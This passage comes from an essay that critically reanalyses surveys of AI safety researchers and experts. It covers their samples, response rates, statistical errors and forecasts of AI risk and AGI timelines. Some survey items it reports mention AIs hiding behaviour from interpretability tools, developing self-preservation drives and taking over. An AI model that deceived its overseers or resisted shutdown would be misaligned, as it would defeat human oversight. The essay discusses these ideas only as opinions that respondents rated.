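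AE Studio compared respondents with the general population using scores from the paper that validated its questionnaire. It reports no adjustment for age, sex, education or country. Since personality scores vary with age and sex, a sample of mostly young men could differ from the general population for reasons unrelated to alignment. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion draws people to work on AI risk and may also discourage bold research. The survey can't test either idea, because it recorded people's traits only once, after they had entered the field. Fewer than 15% of respondents showed a strong taste for risk, but AE Studio reports no comparison with other people.

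AE Studio measured moral values with a three-factor version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *Traditionalism* is respect for authority, loyalty and social stability. *Compassion* covers fairness and care for the vulnerable. *Liberty* means individual freedom, including freedom from government control and the right to personal wealth. Alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, while their liberty scores were spread fairly evenly around the middle of the scale.

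AE Studio reports four significant differences between alignment researchers and effective altruists:

| Trait or value | Higher group | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Effective altruists | t = 2.78 | 0.0058 |
| Agreeableness | Effective altruists | t = 3.07 | 0.0023 |
| Compassion | Effective altruists | U = 8,349 | close to 0 |
| Liberty | Alignment researchers | U = 16,035 | close to 0 |

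A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two populations were really the same. It depends on sample size, so it doesn't show how big the difference is. A t statistic converts into a difference in standard deviations, $d$, as follows:

$$d=t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The differences between the roughly 250 effective altruists and 124 alignment researchers are about 0.31 standard deviations for conscientiousness and 0.34 for agreeableness. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen effective altruist would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen alignment researcher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups scored the same on average.

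AE Studio suggests that effective altruists may be more oriented towards people and do more concrete work. But the effective altruists it surveyed were also older and included many more women. Women tend to score higher than men on agreeableness, and conscientiousness tends to rise in early adulthood. Age and sex could therefore account for some or all of the differences in these two traits.

The U values, which come from the Mann–Whitney test that GovAI also used, don't fit the sample sizes. With 250 people in one group and 124 in the other, the test compares 31,000 pairs. A U of 16,035 would mean that one group scored higher in 52% of them, a tiny difference with a p-value of about 0.6. Both results would make sense if the test included only about 200 effective altruists. Effective altruists would then score higher on compassion in about 66% of pairs, and alignment researchers would score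 higher on liberty in about 65%. Either the company left some people out of these tests, or at least one of the published figures is wrong.

### How many findings would chance produce?

AE Studio also reports that people who discounted the future more heavily, preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later, saw more promise in theoretical alignment research (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). AE Studio calls this correlation moderate, but differences in discounting account for only 3.6% of the variation in support for theory. The 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.01 to 0.35.

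The larger problem is the number of correlations that an analyst could have looked at. When no real effect exists, a test at the 5% level still gives a positive result 5% of the time. For 40 such tests, the expected number of false positives is

$$40\times0.05=2$$

and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 87\%$$

Running 40 tests on random numbers would give about a 70% chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower, so a single result like the one on discounting is close to what chance alone would produce.

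Forty is a low estimate. The write-up mentions 13 personality and values scores (the five traits, the three moral foundations, and scales for risk-taking, discounting, self-control, communal orientation and optimism) and at least 15 opinions. Correlating each score with each opinion would take 195 tests and yield about ten false positives. The company doesn't state how many tests it ran.

By contrast, Ross and colleagues found a real effect in another part of the 1977 paper, where they tested for false consensus on 34 items, including habits, fears and political expectations. Eleven results were significant at the 1% level, when chance would produce about 0.3. All 34 tests used the same 80 students, so they were not independent, as Ross and colleagues point out. This doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them more likely to occur together.

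The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 for 40 tests. The differences in compassion and liberty would pass if their reported p-values are right. The correlation with discounting would fail, as would the differences in conscientiousness and agreeableness. The correction is strict and rejects some real effects, so those last two differences may still be real, but someone should repeat the test before relying on them.

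The gender differences are weaker still. AE Studio reports that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI instead of coexisting with it. They were more likely to want a multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics or a similar subject. About a dozen women took part, so one changed answer would move their percentage by about eight points. If nine of 12 women (75%) agreed with a statement, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 47% to 91%, a range that would include a figure of 55% among men.

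The company used these differences to argue for recruiting more women, though the case for doing so doesn't depend on women holding different opinions. The breakdown of MATS applicants' interests gives that argument some support, since women leaned more than men towards cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together. Being interested in that subject is not the same as preferring coexistence over control, but the MATS sample is much larger.

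The finding that leaders of alignment organisations are unusually optimistic also comes from a small group of about 22. AE Studio concluded that optimism helps to motivate good leaders, but it did not measure how good the leaders were, and founding an organisation might itself make a person more optimistic.

### Predicting opinions from personality

AE Studio also trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict respondents' opinions from their personality and moral scores. It predicted opinions "significantly above chance level", which the company took as evidence that the questionnaires measure something relevant.

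Beating chance is a low bar. If an item has five equally common answers, random guessing is right 20% of the time, or for about 25 of 124 people. A model that was right about 35 people, or 28%, would beat chance by a statistically significant margin and still be wrong about the other 72%. Guessing is easier when some answers are more common than others. Someone who always predicted support for a pause or slowdown would be right more than 60% of the time without knowing anything about anyone's personality.

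AE Studio doesn't explain in its write-up whether it tested the model on people left out of the training data, but its code is public. A random forest can largely memorise a sample of 124 people, so its accuracy on those same people would mean very little.

Even if personality scores predict opinions, this does not show that personality shapes them. The scores could stand in for age, gender or politics, all of which may be related to views on AI. For the item on pausing or slowing AI, the liberty score was the most useful predictor, and AE Studio told a commenter that liberty seemed to mediate researchers' willingness to support a pause. For research on controlling AI, the top predictor was the respondent's self-control, which may be a coincidence. These rankings show which score contributed most to the model's predictions, but not the direction or cause of the relationship, and even the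 top-ranked score can be nearly useless as a predictor.

### Written answers and neglected approaches

Respondents could also write about what alignment research was neglecting, what the typical alignment researcher was like, and anything else they thought relevant. AE Studio had a language model summarise their answers, partly because there were so many and partly because AE Studio's staff had strong opinions on the questions. It published the summary along with the anonymised answers.

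The company then picked out four themes, which it called "opinionated". Respondents described a small, insular field with little agreement on strategy and no good way to measure whether research was helping. They asked for more collaboration with other disciplines, such as cognitive psychology, behavioural science and game theory, though few made practical proposals. They saw alignment researchers as intelligent, mathematically able and altruistic. They also worried that vague standards for who counts as a researcher reward good communicators over people who make progress. The company didn't report how many people raised each point, so readers have to go through the answers to find out.

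AE Studio used a language model for one judgement, but its staff still chose the questions and the themes. The company is open about its interest in "neglected approaches", research directions that few others pursue. It argues that the results support them, because if researchers think the field is off track and leaves plausible approaches unexplored, someone should explore those approaches.

The answers on coverage support this argument. The answers on whether the field is on track are more ambiguous, since a researcher who thinks it is failing might instead want more money for evaluations, or more time. And when respondents rated research directions, they put theory last, the category in which AE Studio thought its own neglected approaches would probably fall. The company accepted respondents' judgement that the field was off track but discounted their ratings of research directions, suspecting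 that they preferred evaluations and interpretability because these offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. That may be true, but the survey contained no question about it.

### Reuse since 2024

AE Studio called the project exploratory and its write-up a first pass. It asked others to replicate the main findings in narrower studies, and recommended that communities regularly check whether they understand their own views. Anyone can reanalyse the results using the company's public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*.

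Few people seem to have followed up on the survey. In the original discussion, a commenter did a small reanalysis comparing published and unpublished researchers. The MATS representative said that interviews about the skills the field needed were broadly consistent with the survey on the importance of work ethic and "soft skills". AE Studio's open letter contains the finding that few respondents thought current methods would succeed, but no new data. Nobody appears to have published a study that asked a new sample of alignment researchers the paired questions.

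The closest successor is a set of opinion polls from 2026. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, including Cameron Berg, who had led AE Studio's survey. It then added one more statement and opened the polls to anyone on the EA Forum, receiving 1,444 votes, an average of 96 per statement. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84% of forum voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was divided.

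Interpretability was among the most popular research directions in 2024. The new result doesn't show that researchers have lost confidence in it, because a method can be promising even if it can't catch an AI that is trying to evade it, and many of the voters may not have been researchers. The panel was also unusual in that, by one commenter's count, about half its members worked mainly on animals, digital minds or preventing extreme suffering. CaML accepted this criticism.

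When CaML launched the polls, it said that people it had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood (*Community polls on alignment controversies II*). But CaML asked voters only for their own views, so its polls can't show whether alignment researchers still misjudge one another.

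## Surveys of technical experts, 2024 and 2025

AE Studio did not know who had seen the link to its survey. Two other surveyors found their contacts through published papers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, contacted people who had published on any of 105 research topics and asked which topics most deserved funding. Severin Field, then a fellow on a summer research programme in Cambridge, wrote mainly to people who had published machine-learning papers and asked what they knew and believed about AI risk. Only about 10% of those contacted responded to each survey.

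### A list built from papers

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), written for IAPS, divides technical research on "AI reliability and security" into 105 areas in 20 categories. The list excludes governance. It draws heavily on a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models (LLMs), and about 15 experts suggested changes to it.

For each area, the team picked key publications as examples, then invited the first authors and some co-authors with relevant experience. It found more people through literature searches and advice from specialists. The team emailed 470 people on 21 December 2024 and sent three reminders in January. Some categories had drawn few answers, so in late February it invited 45 more specialists in those categories.

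By 4 March 2025, 53 of the 515 people invited had rated at least one area, a response rate of 10.3%. O'Brien and colleagues report 10.6%, which would be correct for 500 invitations. Both figures are slightly uncertain because the answers were anonymous and some recipients may have forwarded the form.

The team invited roughly equal numbers of people from each of the 20 categories, regardless of how many people work in each. That makes sense for collecting opinions on every topic, but it means the survey could not have shown what share of the field works in each category, even if all 515 people had answered.

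The field's name also varied. The invitation page called it "AI assurance and reliability", while the machine-learning conference ICML listed the study, *Expert Survey*, as one about "AI safety and security". Omitting "safety" from the invitation page may have attracted some engineers and put off some alignment researchers, or the reverse, but nobody tested this.

### Importance times tractability

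Respondents chose the categories they knew, then rated the areas within them on two five-point Likert scales. The *importance* scale measured agreement that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact". The *tractability* scale measured agreement that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring significant, measurable progress on the area's underlying problems.

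Multiplying an area's two averages gives what O'Brien and colleagues call its "promise", with a maximum of 25. The top-ranked area was "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", which means forecasting what new abilities AI models will gain as developers make them larger. Three people rated its importance and all strongly agreed. Four rated its tractability, and their answers averaged 4.25. The score is therefore

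$$\frac{5+5+5}{3}\times 4.25=21.25$$

With three raters, one person can decide the ranking. If two of them had answered as they did and the third had answered differently, the result would have been:

| Third rater's answer on importance | Average importance | Promise | Rank among 76 areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (the real answer) | 5.00 | 21.25 | 1st |
| Agree | 4.67 | 19.83 | 3rd |
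| Neutral | 4.33 | 18.42 | 6th |
| Disagree | 4.00 | 17.00 | Joint 14th |
| Strongly disagree | 3.67 | 15.58 | 23rd |

Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities had the most raters, 16, and ranked sixth. Reducing one importance rating by a step would lower its score by only 0.27 points, compared with 1.42 for the top area. Sampling error alone still gives a range of about 17 to 20 for its score, if the 16 raters were a random sample and their two ratings were independent. With all other scores fixed, scores in that range would rank the area between third and sixteenth.

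The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, about ten each, for an average of 5.2 per area. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either scale. Of the 76 that remained, 29 had only three or four ratings for importance, including eight of the 15 areas on the published list of the most promising.

That list also contains a mistake. The team intended to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and the limits of LLM reasoning (3.5) scored lower on tractability. Exactly 15 areas do meet the threshold, including two that the list omits: communication between AI agents and "pluralistic value alignment" (designing AI to accommodate several value systems at once).

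The ranking also depends on the choice of $10 million as the budget. "Access control and interface hardening", which covers protecting a model from theft through the systems that connect to it, tied for third-highest in importance (4.75). It came 44th overall because its raters doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much (2.75). O'Brien and colleagues list it separately, with eight other areas, as a possible target for funders with more money or patience.

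### Which of the patterns hold up?

O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as "directional". Their main conclusion is that experts favour practical evaluation and monitoring over theory, but some of the evidence for this is more limited than the long ranking suggests.

Respondents who picked a category saw all of its areas, so a handful of people could raise or lower the rankings of a whole group of areas. Three of the five top-ranked areas come from a single category, the design of tests for particular dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; deception; and cyberattacks). No more than four people rated any of these three. The three lowest-ranked areas were all in deep-learning theory and had three raters each.

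The low ranking of safety theory is better supported. Between 10 and 12 people rated each of the six areas under "theoretical foundations and provable safety", and none of the six placed higher than 45th. These raters had chosen the category as one they knew, so the low ranking probably wasn't due to indifference among outsiders. AE Studio's open-link respondents had also ranked theory last.

Some of the averages conceal strong disagreement, though. Twelve people rated "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", and their tractability answers had an average of 3.33 and a variance of 2.97. Answers spread evenly over all five options would have a variance of a little over 2, so these must have bunched towards the two ends, not around the average. Raters also split sharply over "feature and circuit analysis", a branch of interpretability that came 60th, but agreed that methods for checking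 whether interpretability tools work were promising.

Nearly every respondent (52 of 53) rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal to funders, but a high number was to be expected, because respondents rated fields they knew, presumably often their own, and each had about ten chances to find one worth funding. Because the answers were anonymous, the team could not check whether respondents favoured their own work.

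All the areas under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than LLMs received too few ratings to rank. One cause may be the survey's definition of importance, which requires more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses and so fits a cyberattack better than a biased hiring tool. Respondents also proposed 16 research directions that were not among the survey's 105 areas.

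IAPS nevertheless drew on the survey when it advised the US government on its 2025 plan for AI research and development. The finding that evaluation deserves more money gives some support for such advice, but the order of the top five is not reliable enough to use for this purpose.

### Who filled in the IAPS form

The survey ended with an optional form of four background questions, which 43 of the 53 respondents (81%) completed. The questions covered expertise, position, experience and type of employer, but not age, gender, country or politics.

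| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Main expertise | Machine learning or computer science 84%; public policy or governance 7% |
| Current position | About half academic (PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty); over a quarter in industry research; three people policymakers or professionals with equivalent experience |
| Type of organisation | Mostly academic institutions and nonprofits, then industry; one person in government |
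| Years in main area of expertise | Most often 5–10, then 3–5, then more than 10, then under 3 |

Because the two surveys measured experience differently, this group may only look more experienced than AE Studio's, in which 60% had spent less than two years in alignment. IAPS counted years in any main field, including postgraduate study, so someone with eight years in computer vision and six months in safety would count as having more than five years' experience. The 84% with a technical background mostly reflects whom the team invited.

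### Field's 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey that Field emailed to 1,090 people. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also included around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the researchers on his own programme, the ERA:AI fellowship. He received 111 responses, or about 10%, though he calls the rate uncertain because some respondents may have found the survey another way.

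Field grouped respondents by one question about their current work. The published shares are 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. Those percentages can't come from 111 people, but they exactly match a total of 86, with 57 academics, 14 industry staff, eight safety researchers and seven others. Field notes that only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so many respondents probably left before giving their occupation.

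The group of safety researchers is even smaller in the results on beliefs, where every average is consistent with seven respondents. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship.

Field did not collect personal information such as age, gender or nationality. He asked about professional experience, and the academics had the most, with a median of about five years.

### Familiar ideas under unfamiliar names

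Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another was *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

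| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and about another 16% knew a little about it. The abstract incorrectly describes the 21% as the share who had "heard of" it.

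Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from this gap in knowledge. But 43% of respondents were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the sample, 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

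The link between knowledge and worry is modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. But only 15% of respondents familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the rest.

Those percentages fit 3 people out of 20 and 27 out of 66. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average answer was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. If all seven were among the 20, then 3 of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. In that case, the safety researchers account for a good part of the gap, and the rest could easily be due to chance.

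Field also ran a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three texts warned about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed opinions, though with only about 22 people per text, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result does not support the idea that sceptics would worry more if they read more, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test of that idea.

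### Two camps, or one long scale?

The core of the survey was nine statements about AI. Field found that answers to several of them were correlated, and he describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. They also favour earlier development of AGI, which Field defined as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists". People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to try to preserve itself and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

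The evidence for these outlooks is a set of correlations between statements. A single scale from relaxed to alarmed, with most people somewhere in the middle, would produce the same correlations, so they do not show that respondents fall into two groups. The totals suggest that many respondents held parts of both outlooks. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

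The averages for the three occupations were as follows, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree":

| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
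| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Can seven people carry this comparison? The standard deviation of the answers was typically about 1.2 points, and the averages for academics fit about 55 people. For random samples of those sizes, chance alone would rarely produce a gap larger than

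$$1.96\times1.2\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{7}+\tfrac{1}{55}}\approx0.94$$

The gaps between safety researchers and academics exceed this in the first five rows, though only barely in the fifth, and fall within it in the last four. Industry staff were the least likely to agree that safety work wastes time.

So chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences, but the calculation assumes that the seven are a random sample of safety researchers. Most came from one fellowship, where they had probably read and discussed the same material. Someone who thought catastrophic risk was overblown would also have had little reason to apply. The survey is decent evidence that the seven were more worried than most NeurIPS authors, but very weak evidence of how much the two professions differ.

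### A larger panel of risk experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 people in 37 countries between September and November 2025, recruiting them in several ways. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Of these participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

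The panel was broader than the safety field, with policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Panellists needed two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. About 68% were men, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The paper has 188 named authors, many of them panellists, and roughly a fifth give their affiliation as "independent", a group that surveys of well-known institutions would probably miss.

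Participants estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the next five years. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as usual. Among the most severe risks, the highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. "Catastrophe" here included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. That is far below an existential catastrophe, so these estimates can't be compared with the 10% median from the 2020 survey.

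As in the IAPS survey, participants rated only the subjects they knew, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own. But each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, so even the risk with the fewest raters had twice as many as the IAPS area with the most.

### What surveyors gain and lose by starting from papers

Field returned to the subject with two colleagues in August and September 2025, this time with interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 AI researchers, and 25 agreed to talk. Seven came from literature searches, eight from conference workshops, and ten from personal networks and other participants' recommendations. These were not safety researchers as such, but the study adds another response rate:

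| Study | Main source of names | Invited | Took part | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | NeurIPS authors | 1,090 | 111 | about 10% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Authors of papers on 105 areas | 515 | 53 | 10% |
| Field and colleagues | Papers, workshops and networks | 182 | 25 | 14% |
| Saeri and colleagues, countable invitations only | Expert database and referrals | 826 | 163 | 20% |

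All of these response rates are well below the 55% that GovAI got from its hand-picked list in 2023. Like the people AI Impacts invited, most authors found through their papers have no tie to the surveyor. IAPS first wrote to them four days before Christmas and asked for about ten minutes per category. It offered no payment, but O'Brien and colleagues are considering paying respondents next time. Because 90% of those invited to the IAPS survey did not answer, the worst-case bounds on any percentage from it are 90 points apart.

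Inviting people from a list of authors lets surveyors identify some of the gaps in their responses. IAPS had invited people from every category, so it could tell that fairness and privacy researchers had mostly not replied. But because it had promised anonymity, IAPS, unlike AI Impacts, could not compare respondents with nonrespondents.

Judging expertise by papers is also more independent than using the surveyor's own judgement, which GovAI partly relied on. Outsiders can dispute IAPS's choice of example papers, but they can see which papers it chose.

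The method misses people who do not publish, including company researchers whose work stays internal, grantmakers, many governance staff and most newcomers. Inviting mainly first authors favours those who did the hands-on work over the senior researchers who supervised them. Authors may also have moved to other problems since publishing. IAPS's example paper for one alignment method, iterated distillation and amplification, dates from 2018.

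General machine-learning conferences are a poor place to recruit safety researchers, who make up a small share of their authors. Field wrote to about a thousand people and still had to find most of his safety researchers through his own fellowship. IAPS avoided this problem by choosing papers on safety topics, but it had to decide in advance which topics counted.

Recruiting participants in several ways reaches more kinds of people but leaves some of the recruitment undocumented. Of Saeri and colleagues' 272 participants, 109 (40%) came through a public form or professional networks, where nobody could count the invitations. Field and colleagues asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. Eleven of their 25 participants were current or former employees of leading AI companies. Field and colleagues published only the total number of invitations, so readers can't compare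 how well recruiting through papers, workshops and personal contacts worked.

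## Surveys recruited through conferences, 2026

Conference organisers have lists of names, which surveyors of AI safety researchers usually lack. Two surveys in 2026 drew on such lists. In February the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on existential risk, asked their guests how large the risk is, when AGI will arrive and which work needs more resources. Researchers at the University of Toronto and McGill University recruited participants mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI (IASEAI). They wanted to know why so few people in the field run studies on human subjects.

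Such a list lets a surveyor count the people who didn't answer, but neither team published that number.

### What the Summit's guests expected

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to let the organisers share their answers. The organisers did not report how many people attended, or how many filled in the form but withheld consent, so the response rate is unknown. They noted that including only people who consented adds to any bias already in the guest list. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote most of the summary, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

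| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Middle half | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 59 | 2033 | 2034 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance of existing (optional) | 48 | 2030 | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2026 to 2040 |

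The risk question did not mention AI, so respondents could count a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. At least one respondent thought outright extinction was fairly hard to bring about and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

Respondents also interpreted "permanent disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they did not think was necessarily bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today. The 25% therefore includes some outcomes that might be good for humanity's future, so it is not an estimate of existential catastrophe in the usual sense.

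The organisers defined AGI as AI that "can fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy". A role counted as automated once it was feasible to build machines that did it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. The definition is demanding because many of those roles, such as builder, barber and waiter, involve physical work. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. Of the 59 respondents, 13 (22%) gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2030, and 43 (73%) by 2035.

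A commenter on the results thought the survey understated the uncertainty and cited January 2026 forecasts by AI Futures, the group known for the *AI 2027* scenario. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195, a range of 168 years. Another commenter replied that the two ranges measure different things. Kokotajlo's range describes one person's uncertainty, while the Summit's "2031 to 2036" describes how far people's central estimates differ. Fifty-nine people could all answer 2033 and each be very unsure. Only the 25% question gives any indication of individual uncertainty, and it covers only the early side.

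People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the link was weak (r = −0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation. For a random sample of 59, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.48 to 0.01, so there may be no link.

### Where they wanted more resources

Respondents then said, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), whether the people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems. "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize lasting power, scored highest, with a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-run future good and not just to avoid catastrophe, scored +0.51.

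Takeover by misaligned AI, the problem that gave rise to much of the field, scored an average of −0.14 among 59 respondents. If eight of them had answered "no change" instead of "less", the average would have been about zero. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for the problem, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

Respondents could also pick, from a list of 14 sub-fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were picked most often. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, picked by 15%. If everyone had used all three picks, the average sub-field would have been picked by 3/14 of respondents, or 21%, so technical research was not far below average.

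Respondents could consider technical work the most important sub-field and still not support more of it, because they also consider it the best funded. Their comments show this kind of reasoning. One said they had focused on the issues that seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it anyway.

The organisers also reported that attendees broadly agreed a shortage of talent, not funding, was holding the field back. This came from memos attendees wrote for the event, not from a survey question.

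### The argument over the guest list

The results drew several objections when they appeared on the EA Forum. One commenter argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, which the commenter associated with effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The commenter guessed that this group accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

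If that guess is right, and the 59 represent their group perfectly, the 73% who wanted more work on human takeover would represent 22% of the field. The true figure for the whole field could then be anywhere from 22%, if no one outside the group agrees, to 92%, if everyone does.

The organiser who replied agreed that the guests were selected in this way, and thought it fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter objected that other groups care about existential risk too, and listed five: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and people around Anthropic. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter suggested a tougher test of whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the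 consensus, and guessed that the Summit would get a middling score.

The memos were also a problem, because several widely read ones by prominent people argued for giving priority to AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put them on a reading list. The critic described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people who share certain ideas, have them read memos promoting one of those ideas, poll them, and then announce that the field's leaders agree.

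The organiser conceded that some talks and popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some people had read them before answering. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks from aligned AI did well in those votes, while some that the organisers had promoted did not. The organiser also thought many people had probably filled in the survey before reading much, but didn't have full data on this.

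The memos are unlikely to have produced the whole result. If half the respondents had read them first and the other half averaged zero, the readers would have had to average +1.56, on a scale that stops at 2, to give an overall mean of +0.78. A smaller effect is quite possible. The organisers could look for one by comparing early answers with late ones, if they recorded when each answer came in.

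The same critic found the rating question confusing, and the organiser's reply did not address this. Some respondents may have imagined the whole field growing, and others a fixed budget in which every increase requires a cut elsewhere. Suppose two guests both rank human takeover first, better futures second and misaligned AI last. The guest who imagines growth might answer +2, +1 and 0, while the guest who imagines a fixed budget might answer +1, 0 and −1. Their priorities are identical, but only the second guest seems to want less work on misaligned AI. The minus sign in −0.14 therefore means little. The gap of 0.92 points between human takeover and misaligned AI is more reliable, because both readings of the question would produce the same gap. The objection also doesn't affect the split by timelines, unless people with longer timelines tended to read the question differently.

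Others doubted that the respondents were "leaders and key thinkers". One commenter would use such terms for only a few people in each group, and thought that any gathering as large as the Summit averages together people of very different standing. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* gives this some support, since it says the organisers of that earlier edition wanted to build the professional community and expected the event to be especially useful to people who were less connected. In 2026 the organiser replied that the main lesson was how widely leaders' views ranged. Risk estimates did range from 5% to 95%, but that doesn't show who counts as a leader. The published results include nothing on the respondents' jobs, seniority, employers, age, gender or country.

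Who was invited probably affects the AGI forecasts as well as the risk estimates. As another commenter pointed out, people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety. AI researchers in general disagree far more about dates than the attendees do. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the central estimates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120, by one commenter's reading of the chart. Full automation is harder than automating 90% of roles, which explains some of the difference but hardly all of it.

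Knowing how many people attended would help a lot with claims about the guests themselves. If no more than 85 people attended, the 43 who wanted more work on human takeover were a majority of attendees, whatever the rest thought. If 120 attended, the share who wanted this could be anywhere from 36% to 87%.

### Why the estimates don't form a trend

It is tempting to line up the Summit's figures with earlier ones:

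| Survey | What respondents estimated | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% |
| May 2021, second question | Drastic loss of future value because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | None | 30% |
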